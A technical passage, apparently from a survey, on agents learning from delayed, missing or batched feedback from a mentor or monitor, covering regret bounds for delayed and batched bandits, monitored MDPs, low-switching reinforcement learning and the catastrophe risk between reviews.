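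The number of questions that selective querying saves depends on the problem. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) prove in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* that their learner keeps the best possible worst-case regret. Over T steps, it needs roughly √T labels (about 1,000 in a million steps) if one candidate is better than the rest on average, but many more if candidates are nearly tied. In their simulations, with 225 candidates and 50,000 steps, regret was only slightly higher than with every label. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) needs only on the order of log T queries, but it requires a candidate that is always right.

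A mentor with fixed working hours needs to know in advance how many questions to expect. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts with a chosen query rate and sets the threshold for asking to match it. The learner asks in states that its earlier experience does not cover well, and the designer sets the threshold using an unlabeled sample of states the learner has visited. A threshold that 1% of those states exceed should lead to about 10,000 queries in a million steps. This holds only while new states resemble the sample. When conditions change, the agent asks more often, and the mentor may not have time to answer every question.

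### Rewards that only a monitor reveals

In a Monitored Markov decision process, the agent sees its rewards only through a monitor, such as the supervisor in the earlier example who leaves the room. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. Whether the agent sees a number or "not observed" can depend on the monitor's state, on what the agent does to the monitor, and on the reward itself. Because a reward evaluates an action the agent has already taken, the monitor provides labels but doesn't advise the agent on which action to take.

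*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. The agent can press a button to turn monitoring on. Many learning algorithms explore by optimism, which means assuming that an unknown reward is as high as it could be. Normally the agent tries the action, sees the reward, and corrects its assumption. With monitoring off, both coins look equally valuable, so the agent takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so it learns nothing and takes the small coin again next time. To learn the best policy, it must first press the button, which by itself only loses reward.

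Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a process in which rewards are never observable "hopeless". In a milder case, the agent sees some rewards but never others, and it has to make assumptions about the ones it can't see.

Suppose action A is known to earn 0.3, while action B earns a fixed amount between −1 and 1 that the agent can never see. An optimistic agent takes B forever. If B earns −1, the agent loses 1.3 per step relative to A and never observes anything that would reveal the mistake. A pessimistic agent takes A forever and loses 0.7 per step if B earns 1. An agent could also take B 35% of the time, which limits its loss to about 0.46 per step in either case. No agent can guarantee a smaller loss, so sublinear regret is impossible.

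The best assumption therefore depends on what is at stake. If only lost reward matters, mixing the two actions limits the regret. If B might do irreparable harm, the agent should assume the worst and avoid it, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would. Assuming zero is hard to justify because it makes an invisible action look better than any visible one with a small loss.

An agent also has to decide when to stop trying to observe a reward. If the monitor reveals B's reward in at least 5% of tries, the chance of seeing nothing in 100 tries is at most about 0.6%. After 100 tries without seeing the reward, the agent could reasonably switch from optimism to pessimism. But someone must know the 5% figure, and B must be safe to try 100 times.

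### Absence at random and absence in danger

For labels, a mentor who is absent at random is equivalent to a smaller budget. Suppose a coin toss unrelated to the situation decides whether the mentor is available at each step. To get 10,000 labels from a million steps, the agent then asks with probability 2% instead of 1%. The answers still cover a random 1% of the steps, so the proof by Plaut and colleagues applies unchanged.

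Even random absences are dangerous when the agent needs the mentor's guidance to act safely. In the previous section's example, with one number per state and a million steps, the agent needed up to a few thousand answers in unfamiliar states. Say it needs 2,000, and the mentor answers each query with probability p. The agent then takes an average of (1 − p)/p steps in unfamiliar states without an answer for every answer it gets. That makes 2,000 such steps if p is 0.5 and about 20 if p is 0.99. If each of these steps carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is about 86% in the first case and 2% in the second. A larger query budget doesn't reduce this risk, because the agent needs each answer at the step where it asks.

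If the mentor's absence is related to danger, the equivalence fails for labels too. Suppose 10,000 of the million steps are dangerous and there are again 100 candidates, one of which is always right. Two candidates agree in every ordinary situation and disagree in every dangerous one.

| What the mentor answers | Labels in total | Labels on dangerous steps | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
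| A random 1% of all steps | 10,000 | 100 | At most about 600 |
| A random 1% of ordinary steps, no dangerous ones | 9,900 | 0 | At least 5,000 in the worse case |
| Every ordinary step, no dangerous ones | 990,000 | 0 | At least 5,000 in the worse case |

In the last two rows, the agent sees the same labels whichever of the two candidates is right. Any action it takes on a dangerous step is wrong in one of the two cases, so it makes 10,000 mistakes across both cases and at least 5,000 in one of them. Having almost a hundred times as many labels makes no difference. The proof fails because it requires the query to be independent of both the agent's action and the mentor's. Local generalization helps only where a dangerous state is close to a labeled ordinary state.

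The blackout in San Francisco created such a link, because answers were scarcest in the unusual situation. Selective querying is more vulnerable to this than random querying because it concentrates the agent's questions in unusual situations.

If the mentor is merely less likely to answer in danger, the agent can correct for it. Let p(s) be the probability of an answer in state s, and let z be 1 if an answer arrives and 0 otherwise. The agent then replaces the loss ℓ with

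$$\hat{\ell}_t=\frac{z_t\,\ell_t}{p(s_t)}$$

This estimate equals the true loss on average as long as p(s) is above zero everywhere. The agent can estimate p(s) from its own record of which queries went unanswered. But if the mentor answers 0.1% of the time in dangerous states, 10,000 dangerous steps yield about ten labels, each counted a thousand times, so the estimate is unreliable in any one run. It is also biased if the mentor's absence depends on something the agent can't observe, such as a storm that both ices the road and cuts the connection.

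An agent that does not know why answers are missing can still calculate limits on the true average reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a share h of them is missing, and the visible ones average m, the true average lies between (1 − h)m − h and (1 − h)m + h. For example, an action might earn 0.01 in 99% of cases and −1 in the other 1%, with a monitor that never shows the −1. The visible average is 0.01, but the lower limit is −0.0001, which is the true average, so pessimism gives the right answer. If a monitor hides half the rewards at random from an action that always earns 0.01, the lower limit is about −0.5, and a pessimistic agent would reject a harmless action.

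A mentor can keep p(s) above zero by reserving some time to answer queries drawn at random from all situations, including queries that arrive during a surge. This protects only the labels, because most of the agent's queries during the surge would still be unanswered when it has to act.

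## What late feedback costs when mistakes can be repaired

Theorists have studied late feedback mostly in settings where no single mistake matters much. The standard model is the bandit problem. At each of T steps, the learner takes one of K actions and sees only that action's reward. The learner's regret is the total reward the best single action would have earned over the run, minus the learner's own total.

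When feedback is delayed, the result of an action arrives τ steps later, and the learner has to keep choosing in the meantime. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) gives the example of a website that must show advertisements to other visitors while it waits to find out whether the first one clicks. The learner can use such feedback only as a label. A mentor's late label is more informative than a bandit result because knowing the right action reveals how every action would have done, which theorists call full information.

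### Random rewards and an adversary's rewards

How much delay increases regret depends on how the rewards are set. If each action's rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution, Joulani and colleagues find that delay adds a term to the regret. If an adversary sets the rewards, delay multiplies the regret. The adversary stands for any world that changes in ways the learner can't predict, hostile or not. If the distribution is fixed, a result from 100 steps ago is as useful as a fresh one, but in a changing world it may be out of date.

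Their method for random rewards puts an ordinary bandit algorithm inside a wrapper that stores unused results in a separate queue for each action. When the inner algorithm picks an action, the wrapper checks that action's queue. If the queue holds a result, the wrapper passes it on and the inner algorithm picks again within the same step. If the queue is empty, the learner takes the action repeatedly until a result for it arrives. The inner algorithm's usual regret bound holds because it always receives a result before its next pick, and a stored result is statistically equivalent to a new one.

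The price is that the learner takes some actions more often than the inner algorithm asked. For action i, the surplus is at most G_i, the largest number of results for that action outstanding at any one time, which cannot exceed τ. If Δ_i is the average reward lost by taking action i instead of the best action, and R₀ is the regret without delay, then

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le R_0(T)+\sum_{i}\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

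Suppose there are ten actions, nine of which earn 0.1 less per step than the best, and the delay is 100 steps. The extra term is then at most 9 × 0.1 × 100 = 90, however long the run. The same term appears if the learner skips the wrapper and runs UCB1 on the results that have arrived. UCB1 is a common algorithm that always takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Over a million steps, the delay raises the bound for UCB1 from about 9,950 to about 10,040, an increase of less than 1%.

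Part of this loss comes from the optimism of UCB algorithms, which keep taking the most promising action until late results show that it is poor, then do the same with the next one. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, prove that the resulting loss can be on the order of Kτ. They recommend taking all the remaining actions in turn, so that the learner waits for their results at the same time, and dropping an action once the results show with high confidence that it is worse than another. To get 100 results on each of ten actions with a delay of 100 steps, this method needs about 1,100 steps, while UCB may need 2,000. In their simulations with 20 actions, UCB did better at short delays, and taking turns did better once the delay reached about 200 steps.

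### Running several copies of a learner

Reusing old results in any order can do harm when an adversary sets the rewards. To handle this case, Joulani and colleagues extend a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. Suppose the delay τ is 2 steps. The learner runs three copies of an ordinary algorithm. Copy A decides at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, copy B at steps 2, 5, 8, and copy C at steps 3, 6, 9. The result of step 1 arrives at the end of step 3, in time for A's next decision, so each copy gets feedback on one decision before it makes its next.

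If the algorithm's regret without delay is at most R(T), where R is concave, each of the τ + 1 copies has a regret of at most R(T/(τ + 1)) on its share of the steps. A single action over the whole run cannot earn more than the best action for each share separately, so the total regret is at most

$$(\tau+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau+1}\right)$$

When R(T) grows as √T, the regret bound with a delay of τ steps is √(τ + 1) times the bound without delay, so a delay of 99 steps raises it tenfold. With full information, 100 candidate policies and a million steps, the bound rises from about 1,500 to about 15,000. As the previous section showed, a learner that promptly sees a random 1% of its labels has the same bound. The two bounds match because the delayed learner's 100 copies share nothing, so each learns from only 1% of the labels.

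With full information, no other method can do much better in the worst case. The adversary can divide time into blocks of τ + 1 steps and change the rewards only between blocks. Each block ends before the learner can use any feedback from it, so the learner in effect makes T/(τ + 1) decisions, each of which determines its rewards for τ + 1 steps.

If delays vary, the learner gives each decision to a copy that is not waiting for a result, and creates a new copy when all of them are busy. It needs one more copy than the largest number of results outstanding at once. If delays are independent random draws with a mean of 100 steps, the expected value of that largest number over a million steps is at most about 200, even though a few delays may be far longer. Joulani and colleagues call the largest number outstanding the most important quantity for their algorithms. For a mentor, it would be the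 largest backlog of unanswered questions.

### One learner instead of many copies

For bandits with an adversary, the several-copies method gives a bound of order √((τ + 1)KT). Joulani and colleagues could not say whether this was the best possible, because they had matching lower bounds only for full information. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, showed that it was not. Leaving out logarithms, the best possible guarantee is of order

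$$\sqrt{(K+\tau)\,T}$$

With K = 10 actions, T = 1,000,000 steps and a delay of τ = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound without delay, √(KT), is about 3,200. Running several copies of the learner to handle the delay raises the bound to about 31,800, which is 10 times as large. The bound √((K + τ)T) is about 10,500, or 3.3 times as large as without delay.

The better bound comes from a single copy of Exp3, a standard algorithm that gives each action a weight and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. Before lowering an action's weight, Exp3 divides the loss by the probability of taking that action, the same kind of correction that learners with few labels use. With delayed feedback, it makes this update as soon as each loss arrives. It always chooses without the last τ losses, but each loss improves all later choices, whereas with several copies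 each loss would improve only one copy's choices.

The proof bounds the harm from outdated weights by limiting how quickly the weights can change. If the learning rate, which sets how strongly one loss affects the weights, is at most 1/(eK(τ + 1)), no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + 1/τ per step. Over τ steps, the total growth is less than a factor of e, or about 2.7. An action that the learner would already have begun to avoid with prompt feedback can therefore do only limited damage in that time.

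The formula adds K and τ because they limit the learner for separate reasons. Even without delay, a learner that sees only the loss of the action it takes cannot guarantee regret below order √(KT). With delay, the adversary can again keep the losses constant for blocks of τ steps. Even a learner that saw the losses of all K actions would then face T/τ decisions, each with a loss of up to τ, and its regret could be of order τ√(T/τ) = √(τT).

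### Delays of different lengths

When delays vary, their sum D replaces τT. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin proved a bound of order √((KT + D) ln K) in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (2019). In the example, D is 100 million. The bound would be the same if feedback were late on only 1,000 of the million steps, by 100,000 steps each time.

A few very long delays can still make this bound needlessly weak. Thune and colleagues therefore add Skipper, a procedure that discards any result delayed beyond a set threshold. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so skipping a step adds at most 1 to the total loss. Suppose the first 3,200 steps have delays of about a million steps and the rest have none. Without constants and logarithms, the bound based on total delay is about 57,000. If the learner skips those 3,200 steps, the bound falls to 6,400, with 3,200 for the skipped steps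 and 3,200 for the rest.

In Thune and colleagues' method, choosing the threshold requires knowing either T and D in advance or each delay before the learner acts. Knowing each delay is realistic for some mentors. In medical imaging, for instance, the wait for an expert's annotation depends on work schedules.

Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm counts the results still outstanding at each step and lowers its learning rate as this count adds up. A refined version stops counting a result that has taken too long, but still uses it if it arrives. The basic version guarantees that

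$$\text{Regret}(T)\le 4\sqrt{KT}+\sqrt{8D\ln K}$$

which matches the lower bound for fixed delays up to a constant factor. In the example, the two terms are about 12,600 and 42,900. The total of about 55,500 is more than five times the 10,500 above because it includes the constants and logarithms. It amounts to an average regret of about 0.06 per step.

| Learner | Delays | Order of the regret bound |
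|---|---|---|
| Several copies | Fixed | √((τ + 1)KT) |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Fixed | √((K + τ)T), leaving out logarithms |
| Thune and colleagues | Variable | √((KT + D) ln K) |
| Zimmert and Seldin | Variable | √(KT) + √(D ln K) |

Quanrud and Khashabi had already proved the corresponding bound for full information, √((D + T) ln K), in 2015, according to *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020).

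### Results that never arrive

If a result never arrives, its delay is infinite, and so is the average delay. Bounds that depend on the average then give no guarantee. Bounds based on the number of outstanding results also give no guarantee when a fixed share of results goes missing, because the number missing grows in proportion to T.

For random rewards, Lancewicki and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the slowest results. Let d(q) be the number of steps within which a share q of results arrives. If delays have nothing to do with rewards, their method of taking turns has a regret of order

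$$\min_{q}\left\{\frac{R_0(T)}{q}+d(q)\right\}$$

Suppose half of the results arrive within ten steps and the other half never arrive. With q = 0.5, the bound is about twice the regret without delay, plus ten. The learner can ignore the missing half because the results it sees are a fair sample.

If results arrive less often for the best action than for the others, say only 10% of the time, a learner that takes turns keeps taking every other action while it gathers evidence about the best one. Lancewicki and colleagues also propose a version that works in phases and, within each phase, stops taking an action once it has enough results for that action. It then takes only the best action while it waits for the missing results, which adds no regret. In simulations with ten actions, this version earned more than simple turn-taking.

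### When silence carries information

A missing result can be informative. In *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), an advertiser wants to know which ad leads to the most purchases, or "conversions". A viewer who will never buy looks the same as one who will buy next week. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that the model assumes a known distribution of delays, which lets the learner account for purchases that haven't happened yet. For example, if 30% of eventual buyers buy on the first day and 3% of viewers have bought by the end of it, about 10% of viewers will eventually buy. Without the 30% figure, the learner could not tell an ad whose buyers take longer from one that attracts few buyers. A mentor who replies only to object creates the same ambiguity, since silence could mean approval, a backlog or a lost connection.

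Late feedback does more harm when the link between delay and reward differs between actions. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated three actions over 60,000 steps. Successes of the best action and failures of the other two took 5,000 steps to arrive, while all other results arrived immediately. At first, the learner therefore saw only failures from the best action and only successes from the others. UCB favoured the wrong actions early on and never made up the loss. The ordinary turn-taking method dropped the best action permanently, so its regret grew in proportion to T.

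Their remedy uses upper and lower limits on each action's average reward, like those in the previous section, with the missing results counted as all successes or all failures. The learner drops an action only if its upper limit is below another action's lower one, after allowing for chance. The regret is then at most of order

$$R_0(T)+\ln K\cdot d\!\left(1-\tfrac{\Delta}{4}\right)$$

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other. If the gap is 0.2, the learner has to wait until 95% of the results are in. When delays are independent of rewards, half of them would do.

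Learning can be impossible when some results never arrive. Suppose two actions each succeed in half of the cases the learner sees, and 10% of each action's results never arrive. If the missing results are all successes for one action and all failures for the other, the true success rates are 55% and 45%. The learner can't tell from the results it sees which action is better, so no algorithm can guarantee to lose less than 0.05 per step on average. Lancewicki and colleagues use a similar pair of possible worlds to prove that their bound is close to the best possible.

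### Episodes and situations

A bandit learner faces the same choice at every step. In an episodic Markov decision process, the learner's actions move it from state to state, and it returns to the start after a set number of steps. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the record of an episode arrives late. They compare a learner that updates its policy whenever new information arrives with one that waits before using it. For optimistic algorithms of either type, delay adds a term that depends on the expected delay, the episode length, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the number of episodes. The term therefore matters less as the learner completes more episodes, as it does for bandits with random rewards.

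If an adversary changes the losses from one episode to the next, the regret caused by delay again grows with the length of the run. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (2022) splits the regret in this case into what the learner would lose on the feedback it has received and the extra regret caused by delay. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) makes the same split and obtains the optimal dependence on the numbers of states and episodes, which is a square root in each. One of its lemmas has a term proportional to 1/η and another proportional to η times the total delay, where η is the learning rate. Choosing η to balance the two terms makes their sum grow as the square root of the total delay, as in the bandit bounds.

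An agent with a mentor also needs to act differently in different situations. Levy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, compares the learner with the best of a finite set of policies that map situations to actions. If the learner can work with the whole set directly, delay adds a term of order √(D ln N) to the regret bound, where N is the number of policies, and this order is optimal. If the set is too large for that, Levy's learner fits a function that predicts the loss of each action in each situation. Its delay term exceeds the one in the lower bound by a factor of the square root of the longest delay, which is at most ten if no delay exceeds 100 steps. It is unclear whether a better algorithm could close this gap.

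Actions can also be continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle. When the loss is a convex function of the action, *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) converts algorithms for prompt feedback into algorithms for delayed feedback. If the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, the delay term falls from (TD)^(1/3) to √D, where T is the number of steps and D is the total delay across them. With a million steps and a delay of 100 on each, the term falls from about 46,000 to 10,000, before constants. Algorithms for delayed feedback also work when feedback comes in batches, because each result can be treated as delayed until its batch ends, as in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) and *Prudent-Banker* (2026).

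Designers often don't know whether rewards will behave like random draws or like an adversary's choices. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) belongs to a line of work on algorithms that do well in either case.

### Why these bounds do not rule out catastrophe

All of these bounds assume that the loss at each step is limited. Skipper can disregard a step because the loss there is at most 1. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one wrong action can eliminate all the reward in the remaining steps, up to a million in the running example. If the losses were rescaled so that a catastrophe counted as 1, a regret bound of 10,500 would allow the learner 10,500 more catastrophes than the best action would cause.

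Even the mild penalty for random rewards is too large for a guarantee against catastrophe, which requires the total added risk to go to zero as T grows. In the example with ten actions, the penalty stays at 90. The bandit model also assumes that the learner faces the next choice regardless of what it did before, and the episodic model returns it to the start, but an agent in Hell has neither advantage.

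The learner in these models also keeps acting while it waits. The wrapper for random rewards repeats an action until a result arrives, so with a delay of 100 steps it can take an untested action about 100 times before learning anything about it. If the action has a 1% risk of catastrophe each time, the risk over those 100 attempts is about 63%. An agent that stopped after its first attempt would avoid the other 99, but it would still have to make the first, because an agent in a bandit problem can learn about an action only by taking it.

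## Learning from reviews held at intervals

A mentor may also review the agent's record on set dates instead of answering question by question. Doctors test treatments similarly, treating one group of patients and waiting for the results before planning the next group. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies how many groups a trial needs and how large each should be. The learner in the paper makes T choices in M batches. It plans each batch in advance and sees the results only at the review that ends the batch. M can range from 1, where the learner sees no results until it has made all its choices, to T, where it sees the result of each choice before making the next.

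### Why a handful of reviews is enough

As in the turn-taking method for late feedback, the learner takes its two actions equally often until a review shows that one is clearly better, and then takes only that one. Before the last batch, it picks whichever action has the higher average, even if the lead is small, because anything it learned during that batch would come too late to use.

The best timing depends on what the learner can still get wrong. Ignoring constants and logarithms, t steps are enough to detect a gap of 1/√t between the two average rewards, which is 0.01 after 10,000 steps. A smaller gap may go unnoticed, and if the next review comes at step t′, it can cost the learner about t′/√t by then. Perchet and colleagues space the reviews so that this cost is the same amount, a, for every batch:

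$$t_1=a,\qquad t_m=a\sqrt{t_{m-1}}$$

The first batch is short because the learner starts with no information. The gap could be as large as 1, so each step spent on the wrong action could cost a full unit of reward. Later batches can be much longer because only small gaps remain undetected. Three batches, for example, end at steps a, a^(3/2) and a^(7/4). The last of these must equal T, so a = T^(4/7). For M batches, the same reasoning gives a regret of order

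$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

Perchet and colleagues prove that no learner with M batches can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithms and constants. For a million steps, the formulas give these values:

| Batches | Reviews before the last batch, at step | Order of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 | 1,250 |
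| One per step | Every step | 1,000 |

The regret equals √T multiplied by T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))). In the table, this second factor is 10, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.25. Each extra batch slightly more than doubles 2^M − 1, which reduces the factor to just under its square root, so the factor quickly approaches 1. Four batches bring it below 2 for a million steps, and five do so for a trillion. The number of batches needed to match continuous learning therefore grows only as log log T.

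Equal intervals do much worse. With five equal batches, the first review comes at step 200,000. If one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, the learner has already lost 100,000 in reward by then, compared with about 625 if the first review comes at step 1,250.

Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations with a gap of 0.1, comparing five-batch schedules with UCB2, an algorithm that repeats each action in ever longer runs. UCB2 usually had lower regret. But the five-batch schedule above had lower regret when rewards were normally distributed and there were between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, even though UCB2 used about 50 batches. They estimate that a medical study that waits six months for each set of results would take a year and a half with their schedule. With UCB2, the study could need 56 batches, which would take 28 years.

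More reviews are worthwhile if the gap may be large. With a gap of 0.1, a continuous learner's regret over a million steps is of order (log T)/0.1, or about 140, far below 1,000. To stay close to this, the learner should hold a review each time its record has grown by a fixed factor, T^(1/M) for M batches. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), its regret bound is then larger than the continuous learner's by the same factor, which is ten with six batches and about two with 20.

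### Who chooses the dates

The schedules so far fix every review date in advance. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, also let the learner choose each date after seeing the results of the previous review. They prove that this freedom can reduce the worst-case regret by at most a factor of order M². Since M need only be about log log T, dates fixed in advance are essentially as good when the horizon is long. In the hardest cases, the gap is slightly too small to detect at the latest review, so the results look almost the same as if there were no gap, and the learner has little reason to move the next date.

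The theorem is less conclusive at practical horizons because M² is 9 for three batches, while three batches and continuous learning differ by only a factor of 2.7 over a million steps. Gao and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the M². *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) also gives a lower bound that covers review dates chosen during learning, for problems in which similar actions earn similar rewards.

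Reviewers may also set dates to suit their own calendars. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* scores such a schedule by α, the largest ratio between the length of a batch and the number of steps before it. With K actions, T steps and random rewards, the regret is at most of order √(αKT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the reviewers meet each time the number of steps doubles, α is 1, and about 20 reviews in a million steps give the same order of regret as learning after every step. If they stop after step 10,000 and leave the other 990,000 unreviewed, α is 99 and the bound is about ten times as large.

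A handful of reviews is enough only if the rewards keep the same distribution. If they can change unpredictably, the regret is at least of order

$$\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+\dots+b_M^2}$$

where b_1 to b_M are the lengths of the batches. Equal batches minimise this sum, but even five equal batches give about 447,000 over a million steps. A thousand equal batches bring it down to about 32,000, the same order as when every result arrives 1,000 steps late. An agent in a changing world therefore needs regular reviews for as long as it runs.

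### Agents that rarely change their policy

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe practical reinforcement learning as a cycle in which an agent runs, analysts study its data, and a revised agent replaces it. Approving the new policy may be the burdensome part. Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, give the example of medicine, where experts must approve each new treatment policy before anyone uses it.

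The agent plays K episodes of fixed length in a world with finitely many states and actions. It keeps two estimates of each action's value in each state. It updates the first after every visit but acts on the second, which it refreshes only when the number of visits reaches certain thresholds. After an initial phase, these thresholds grow geometrically, so refreshes become rarer. The regret bound is of the same order as for an agent that updates its policy after every episode, but the number of policy changes grows only as log K.

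A visit count can reach its next trigger at any time, however. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that somebody must therefore monitor the data in real time. Their own agent fixes all its review dates before it starts. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, had already reduced the dependence on the number of steps to log log T. For a small problem with H = 5, S = 10, A = 2 and a million episodes, the three bounds compare as follows, before constants:

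| | Bound on policy changes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | H³SA log(K/A), counting each state and step separately | 33,000 |
| Qiao and colleagues | HSA log log T | 270 |
| Zhang and colleagues | H + log log K | 9 |

The number of reviews has to grow with the length of the task, unlike in the bandit problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a treatment that has several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may leave, and the doctors collect too little data to improve the second. Each new policy extends the agent's knowledge only a few stages further. Huang and colleagues also show that a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation explores slowly. An agent that can pick at random among several policies within a batch needs far fewer batches, which helps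 explain Zhang and colleagues' low figure.

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, tested how few policies an agent needs to deploy while learning. Their algorithm, BREMEN, deploys one policy for 100,000 or 200,000 steps and uses the data to train several models of how the robot moves. It then trains a new policy to imitate the one it has just run and improves it inside the models, in small steps, so that it stays close to situations the data cover. On four simulated walking and running tasks, BREMEN learned successful policies from scratch with 5 to 10 deployments. The standard algorithm SAC learned from less data but changed its policy after every step, so it used at least 100,000 deployments. When SAC was limited to as few deployments as BREMEN, it often made hardly any progress.

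These results come from simulators, where a robot that falls can start again. BREMEN starts with a random policy and runs it for at least 100,000 steps before the first update. On a real robot near people, this interval could be the most dangerous part of the run.

Later work has mostly reduced other drawbacks of learning in batches. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines few policy changes and near-optimal regret with a shorter burn-in, the period before the regret guarantee takes effect. In the small example above, ignoring constants and logarithms, the burn-in falls from about 3 × 10^26 steps for an earlier algorithm to about 200 million, which is still 40 times the length of the whole run.

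*The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) considers learners that choose actions according to the situation. With very few batches, such a learner does worse if it doesn't know in advance how clearly the best action stands out. This disadvantage disappears once the number of batches passes a threshold of order log log T. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) adds a limit on how much the learner can remember from one batch to the next.

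### The risk between two reviews

Matsushima and colleagues want few deployments partly for safety, because methods for safe learning often lose their guarantees when combined with neural networks, so somebody has to validate each new policy before using it. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) plan updates under a limit on the expected number of updates that make the policy worse. If each update has a 1% chance of doing so, a limit of 0.1 allows ten updates. Waiting longer makes each update more likely to be an improvement, and in their model a limit ten times stricter adds only a fixed amount to the waiting time. A harmful update in this model lowers average performance but does no irreparable damage.

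Rare reviews are safer if the danger comes from changing the policy, but some danger may also come from each step the agent takes on its own. A review gives the agent labels, but no guidance if it meets an unfamiliar state before the next review. The bounds above limit the total loss over a run, but the largest part of the risk may fall between two reviews.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent has a constant probability p of causing a catastrophe at each step. The risk over an interval of b steps is then

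$$1-(1-p)^b$$

which is close to pb when pb is small. If p is one in a million and the run lasts a million steps, the longest interval in each schedule carries the following risk:

| Schedule | Longest interval | Risk in that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 batches, spaced for learning | 861,000 steps | 58% |
| 5 batches, spaced for learning | 378,000 steps | 31% |
| 3 equal batches | 333,000 steps | 28% |
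| 100 equal batches | 10,000 steps | 1% |

The schedules rank differently for learning. With 100 equal batches, the first review comes at step 10,000, so the worst-case regret is of order 10,000, while three well-spaced batches achieve 2,700. Someone who cared only about regret would choose the three-batch schedule, with its 58% interval, which needs 97 fewer reviews.

More frequent reviews alone do not prevent catastrophes. The risk over the whole run is 63% under all four schedules, because the chance of a catastrophe at each step is the same. Reviews reduce harm only if the reviewers can act on what they find. Suppose the one-in-a-million event is instead a fault that does damage at every step until the reviewers repair it at the next review. The agent would then run with a fault for about 293,000 steps on average under the first schedule, 150,000 with three equal batches, and 5,000 with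 100.

The hazard may also fall as the agent learns, which would justify longer intervals later in the run. But a run without a catastrophe is weak evidence of a low hazard. After n such steps, reviewers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only hazards above about 3/n per step. To keep the risk in the next interval below 1% for every hazard they cannot rule out, they must hold the next review within about n/300 steps, or 100 steps after 30,000 safe ones. If they waited for the number of safe steps to double, as a good learning schedule allows, the risk could be as high as 95%. Even the n/300 limit assumes that the policy stays the same, and a review that changes the policy makes the earlier record less relevant.

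## Acting on information about an earlier state

Guidance that arrives late may no longer fit the situation. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in machines without a mentor, such as robots that react to old camera images or receive commands over a slow network. Much of the theory also applies to mentors, because they too see an old state and pick an action for a later one.

### The old state and the actions since

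In a delayed Markov decision process, the agent at step t sees the state of τ steps earlier. It also remembers the actions it has taken since. Theorists call the two together an augmented state:

$$x_t=(s_{t-\tau},\,a_{t-\tau},\,a_{t-\tau+1},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one metre at a time, and its latest image, taken three steps ago, shows it at metre 10. If it has since moved forward twice and back once, it is probably at metre 11. To calculate its belief, the probability of each possible present state, the agent starts from the old state and applies the transition probabilities of each action in turn. Older images add no information because the process is Markov.

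The next image will show the state at step t − τ + 1, whose probabilities depend only on the old state and the first action in the list, both of which are in the augmented state. That action then drops off the list and the newest one joins it. A delayed process is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with more states, and standard methods can solve it. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) adds the condition that rewards arrive together with the states they belong to, since an early reward could reveal part of a state the agent has not yet seen.

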